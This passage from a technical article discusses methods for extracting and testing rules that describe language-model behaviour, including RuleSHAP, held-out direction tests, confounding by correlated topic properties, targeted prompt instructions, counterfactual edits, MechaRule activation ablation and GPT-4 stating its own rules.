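Adding more random queries is an inefficient way to decide between the planted rule and its rival. The investigator should instead ask about uncommon, positive topics with a technicality of 5, where a few long answers would be strong evidence against the rival. These chosen topics can't count towards the 656, because they don't come from the same distribution. The TREPAC paper notes the same difficulty with TREPAN generating extra examples for each branch, which would require a new analysis of the guarantee. An investigator can still use both kinds of query by keeping separate records, using the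 random queries to bound the overall error and the chosen ones to decide between conditions.

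## Rules from unmodified models and tests by intervention

Sovrano ran RuleSHAP on unmodified models, for which there was no correct rule to compare the results with. The extracted rules describe each model's ordinary behaviour. The table summarises the main rules, drawn from the five highest-ranked for each output score. "Harder" text means text with a higher Gunning-Fog index.

| Model | Main patterns |
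|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Common topics get longer and easier text. Positive topics get more positive text. |
| GPT-4o mini | Common topics get easier text and controversial topics get harder text. Positive topics get more positive text. |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Interdisciplinary, dense or technical topics get harder text. Technical topics with little controversy get less subjective text. |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Common topics get easier text and controversial topics get harder text. Dense, uncommon or negative topics get more subjective text. |

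Sovrano acknowledges that some of these patterns are unsurprising, such as positive topics getting positive explanations. Like the subjectivity scores, the readability patterns may partly reflect technical vocabulary that a topic requires.

Summaries as short as "common topics get easier text" also hide exceptions. One of the detailed rules for Llama 3.1 8B covers 300 topics that are common, controversial and positive but not very technical. Explanations of these topics are almost as hard to read as those of 225 uncommon, negative topics, averaging 19.1 on the Gunning-Fog index compared with 19.8.

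### The same direction on new topics

Sovrano tested whether the patterns held beyond one sample by randomly splitting Llama 3.1 8B's topics five times, each time extracting rules from one part and testing them on the rest. Direction consistency is the share of held-out topics on which a rule's effect had the same sign as in the training data. It was 1.00 for length and 0.96 each for readability, sentiment and subjectivity, with a mean of 0.97.

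Tossing a coin would give 0.5, so the patterns are probably real regularities. But many wrong rules also get the direction right. In the 25-topic table used earlier to explain the algorithms, answers are long (scored 1) only if commonness is at most 2 and positivity is at least 3. Here is how four rules do on it:

| Rule for longer answers | Topics covered | Average score inside the rule | Average score outside | Exact match? |
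|---|---|---|---|---|
| common ≤ 0.5 and positive > 0.5 | 6 | 1.00 | 0 | yes |
| common ≤ 0.7 and positive > 0.5 | 9 | 0.67 | 0 | no |
| common ≤ 0.5 | 10 | 0.60 | 0 | no |
| positive > 0.5 | 15 | 0.40 | 0 | no |

All four rules correctly link their condition to longer answers and would still do so on new topics of the same kind, but only the first rule produced the data.

The sign also doesn't show how large an effect is. Suppose answers inside a rule score 0.04 higher for subjectivity on average than answers outside it, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.37. If a researcher compares 1,000 topics inside the rule with 1,000 outside it, the difference in average score will have the right sign about 99% of the time, even though nobody reading the answers would notice a difference.

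Correlated properties cause a worse problem, because a rule's direction can be stable but opposite to the property's real influence. The next table describes 1,000 invented topics and the Gunning-Fog index of their explanations.

| | Common topics | Uncommon topics |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | 100 topics, index 19 | 400 topics, index 18 |
| Not technical | 400 topics, index 15 | 100 topics, index 14 |
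| Average of all 500 | 15.8 | 17.2 |

Among equally technical topics, common ones get text that is one point harder. But common topics are rarely technical, so their text is 1.4 points easier on average. A rule that common topics get easier text would therefore pass every held-out test, because the held-out topics have the same correlation between commonness and technicality.

Comparing only topics of similar technicality would expose the error, if the data includes a column for technicality. Sovrano uses SHAP to group correlated properties and give each group joint credit, but this doesn't show which property in the group matters.

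The same problem affects comparisons between models. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harder text for technical topics and GPT-4o's easier text for common ones could be the same tendency, described using two correlated properties. Sovrano suggests that the differences in readability and subjectivity plausibly reflect how developers tuned the models. This is possible, but each model also had its own topics and ratings. Running the models on one shared list of topics with one set of ratings would be a better way to find out.

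### Giving an instruction only where a rule fires

Sovrano next used four of Llama 3.1 8B's rules to decide when to give the model an extra instruction. One rule covers topics rated 4 or 5 for conceptual density, 1 or 2 for commonness, 5 for negativity and at most 3 for neutrality. It matches 173 topics, less than 2% of the model's list. For those topics only, Sovrano told the model to use a strictly objective, neutral tone and to avoid opinions and emotive language. The average subjectivity score fell from 0.53 to 0.15.

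| Topics that the rule selects | Number | Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, uncommon, negative, not very neutral | 173 | Subjectivity | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Little controversy, moderately neutral | 55 | Subjectivity | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Uncommon, negative, not very neutral | 225 | Gunning-Fog | 19.83 | 14.64 |
| Common, controversial, positive, moderately neutral, not very technical | 300 | Gunning-Fog | 19.10 | 14.55 |

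For the two readability rules, the instruction asked for short sentences and common words. All four changes were significant at p < 0.001.

This is useful to an operator, who can correct a fault in a small group of answers and leave the rest alone. It does not show that density, rarity and negativity make the model subjective. Those properties of the 173 topics stayed the same and only the instruction changed, so the fall in the score measures its effect. Telling the model to be objective would probably lower the score of any 173 subjective explanations, however Sovrano had chosen them.

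The experiment suggests that the rule can select cases where the instruction has something to correct. Sovrano could have measured how much the rule adds by giving the same instruction for 173 randomly chosen topics.

Part of the fall from 0.53 to 0.15, though probably not most of it, might have happened whatever the instruction said. RuleSHAP tends to select rules whose topics happened to get extreme scores, and almost any change to the prompt produces new explanations, which would tend to score closer to the average. Testing an irrelevant instruction would show how large this effect is. Sovrano also notes that changing one aspect of style can affect others, such as length.

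### Changing the condition itself

To test whether a rule's condition causes the behaviour, a researcher has to change the condition and keep the instructions the same. *LIBERTy* (2026), a framework for testing concept-based explanations, defines a concept's causal effect as the change in the model's prediction when an intervention gives the concept a new value, either for one text or averaged over many.

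In *LIBERTy*, changing one concept also changes the concepts that depend on it. A test of a rule's exact wording needs the other properties to stay fixed, which is closer to the approach of *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026). In its example, a language model rewrites a sentence about a papaya to change the fruit's softness. The procedure accepts the new sentence if the softness rating has changed as intended and the number of other properties that changed is within a limit, which the example sets at one. Colour is the only other property, so the second check can never fail. A limit of zero would be much safer when properties are correlated.

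Even an edit that changes only one attribute needs a comparison, because language models react to small changes in wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence and kept the gender the same, it changed its answer to 14.1%. The difference is about seven questions and is not statistically significant, so the 14.9% figure alone is not evidence of gender bias.

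Yang and colleagues therefore compare each edit with a paraphrase that alters a similar share of the text. They also recommend measuring changes in the model's probabilities, since the answer stays the same when the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%. When they applied these methods to an earlier study of medical prompts, only 5 of 120 tests showed an effect beyond that of the paraphrases. With the same methods, they did find a clear gender bias in a task of guessing people's occupations from their biographies.

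A test of the negativity condition in the subjectivity rule could go like this:

1. Invent an obscure, conceptually difficult topic, such as a new industrial solvent, and write two prompts about it. One mentions that most reports on the solvent are critical, and the other that most are favourable.
2. Rate both versions on all eleven properties. Discard the pair if density, commonness or another property that should have stayed the same has changed.
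3. Paraphrase the critical version, changing about as many words as separate the two prompts.
4. Over many such topics, check whether making the reports favourable lowers the subjectivity score more than paraphrasing does.
5. Repeat the test with common topics. The rule requires a topic to be both uncommon and negative, so changing negativity should matter much less here.

The fifth step is the most informative, because a model that was simply more subjective about all negative topics would pass the first four. Positivity, negativity and neutrality overlap so much that no edit could change only one of them, so the test would have to treat them as a single property. It would also measure the model's response to a statement about the reports, which may differ from its response to a real topic it learned about in training.

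### Disabling parts of the model

J-Miner's word deletions also changed the input, whereas MechaRule leaves the prompt alone and intervenes inside the model. Sovrano and colleagues presented MechaRule in August 2026 at KDD, a data-mining conference. It uses the columns they had a language model propose. Because it needs access to a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute, they used three open models: Qwen2-7B, Qwen2-1.5B and GPT-J-6B.

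For arithmetic, there are about 359,000 problems in addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The procedure has four stages.

1. RuleSHAP extracts rules that predict whether the model will answer correctly. Each rule divides the problems into those that meet its condition and those that don't. The researchers analyse problems the model got right separately from those it got wrong, so that any change in outcome is easy to interpret.
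2. A fast approximate method shortlists activations that might matter, and another selects a varied sample of problems.
3. The program disables a large group of activations by replacing each with its average value while the model writes its answer. If this clearly changes fewer than 20% of the outcomes, the program discards the whole group. Otherwise it splits the group in half and tests each half, continuing down to single activations.
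4. For each influential activation that remains, RuleSHAP learns a new rule, which predicts the problems on which disabling that activation changes the outcome.

The 20% threshold allows for sampling error, so an activation can qualify with a measured effect below 20%. For example, one qualified even though disabling it changed only 11% of outcomes in the more affected group. The table gives the arithmetic results. MCC is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which here measures how well a rule's predictions agree with the actual changes in outcome. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for guessing.

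| Model | Accuracy | Influential activations | With a rule of held-out MCC ≥ 0.70 | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 71.8% | 135 | 114 | 100% | 72.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 55.2% | 40 | 12 | 100% | 48.6% |
| GPT-J-6B | 2.0% | 310 | 115 | 100% | 11.7% |

The last two columns count an answer if disabling at least one of the influential activations on its own changed it. This makes the 100% figures less impressive than they look, since disabling one particular activation in an early layer of Qwen2-7B made wrong at least 97% of the sampled answers that had been right. The 72.8% figure also doesn't mean that the model's accuracy could be raised by that much, because each problem may require disabling a different activation.

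Sovrano and colleagues checked the group search against an exhaustive search that disabled every shortlisted activation separately. For one splitting rule per model and direction, the group search found 456 of the 596 activations that could turn right answers wrong, including all 89 of the strongest, but only 24 of the 207 that could turn wrong answers right. One likely reason it missed so many of the latter is that disabling hundreds of activations together damages the model's arithmetic so badly that a wrong answer stays wrong, even if disabling one of them alone would have corrected it.

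### Influential activations without a good rule

Across all six settings, which include arithmetic and a safety-related task, the search found 1,749 influential activations. Of these, 399 (23%) had rules with a held-out MCC of at least 0.70. For arithmetic alone, 241 of 485 (about half) did. If disabling an activation changes the outcome on 100 of 1,000 problems and its rule also fires on 100, an MCC of 0.70 means that about 73 problems are in both groups.

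RuleSHAP found rules for 1,087 of the other 1,350 activations, but these rules scored below 0.70 on held-out cases or covered too few cases. It found no rule for the remaining 263. So researchers can often establish that an activation matters without being able to say accurately when.

When Sovrano and colleagues selected and scored the rules on all available cases, 1,210 activations reached an MCC of 0.70. The columns therefore usually contained tests that could describe the observed changes, but it was hard to find descriptions that also held for new cases. Some activations may have no short condition because they contribute a little to many kinds of problem.

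The figures for Qwen2-7B's arithmetic do not fit this account. By the held-out measure, 114 activations had good rules, but only 41 did by the measure that used all the data. Scores normally fall on new cases, so this reversal suggests that the held-out problems were easier to predict or too few to give steady scores, and the count of 114 may be unreliable.

Sovrano and colleagues also tested how much the first stage contributes. When they shuffled the labels before extracting the splitting rules, making those rules meaningless, the number of activations with good final rules fell from 399 to 124. When they used no splitting rules and clustered the cases by the model's internal representations instead, the number was 342. Meaningless splitting rules are therefore clearly harmful, but learned ones are only somewhat better than none. The final rules for the 124 activations still came from real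 changes in outcome, so they aren't necessarily false discoveries. Shuffling those changes as well would show how many rules look good by chance.

Even a good final rule may not identify the condition that makes an activation matter. Disabling an activation shows that it affects the answer, but RuleSHAP learns the rule's condition by comparing different problems, as it does with topics. Suppose a rule says that an activation matters when the first number is divisible by 3. Changing 12 to 13 removes the divisibility, but it also makes the number odd. Changing 12 to 14 keeps the number even, but the sum still changes. Testing the condition properly would take many such pairs, which are easy to construct in arithmetic because a researcher can choose any numbers. Sovrano and colleagues claim only that their evidence shows activations are necessary for certain outcomes, not that they are sufficient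 or that the rule is the only correct description.

### Asking the model for its rule

An approach that takes less work is to ask the model which rule it is following. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) tested this with GPT-4 in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*. They showed it small groups of objects that differed in size, colour and shape, labelled according to a hidden rule such as "blue or small". GPT-4 had to state the rule and then label the next group. They turned its stated rules into code and checked whether the code produced the same labels as GPT-4.

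| | Rules about an object's own features | Rules that also involve other objects in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Number of hidden rules | 34 | 78 |
| GPT-4's labels that agreed with its stated rule | 96.3% | 95.5% (from a sample of 16 rules) |
| Final stated rules that matched the hidden rule | 44.1% | 0% |
| Late accuracy without stating a rule | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| Late accuracy when stating a rule | 93.4% | 68.7% |

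"Late accuracy" covers the last quarter of the objects, when GPT-4 had seen most of the examples. The matching criterion was more lenient than exact recovery because it accepted any wording that correctly labeled all the objects shown. GPT-4's rule for "circle or blue" was once "blue or (yellow or green circle)", which is clumsy but equivalent. Its rule for "blue or small" was "small (triangle or rectangle)", which matched only 70% of the labels.

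Loo and colleagues conclude from the high agreement that the stated rules and the labels probably come from a common representation inside the model. But GPT-4 wrote the rule before the labels in the same answer, so it may simply have applied the rule it had just written. The fall in accuracy also suggests that stating a rule changed how GPT-4 labelled the objects. A better test would collect the labels in one conversation and ask for the rule in another, so that the stated rule could not influence the labels.

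The hidden rules also came from examples in the prompt, whereas an auditor usually wants to know about habits the model learned in training. GPT-4o might not be able to report that it writes more about common topics, even if it does so consistently. Its answer could still be a useful candidate rule, particularly if it mentions a property that has no column in the auditor's table. The auditor could then test the rule on explanations written before anyone asked the question.

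The match rates are for a version of GPT-4 that Loo and colleagues queried in April 2024, and newer models may do much better. A model may also change without notice. When the researchers queried the same named version again in March 2025, with slightly different instructions, they could not reproduce its earlier performance. Its late accuracy on rules involving other objects had fallen from 73.7% to 69.3%, and they suspect that OpenAI had altered the model. Rules extracted with RuleSHAP can become outdated in the same way, so an auditor should record when the model gave its answers and repeat some of the prompts later.
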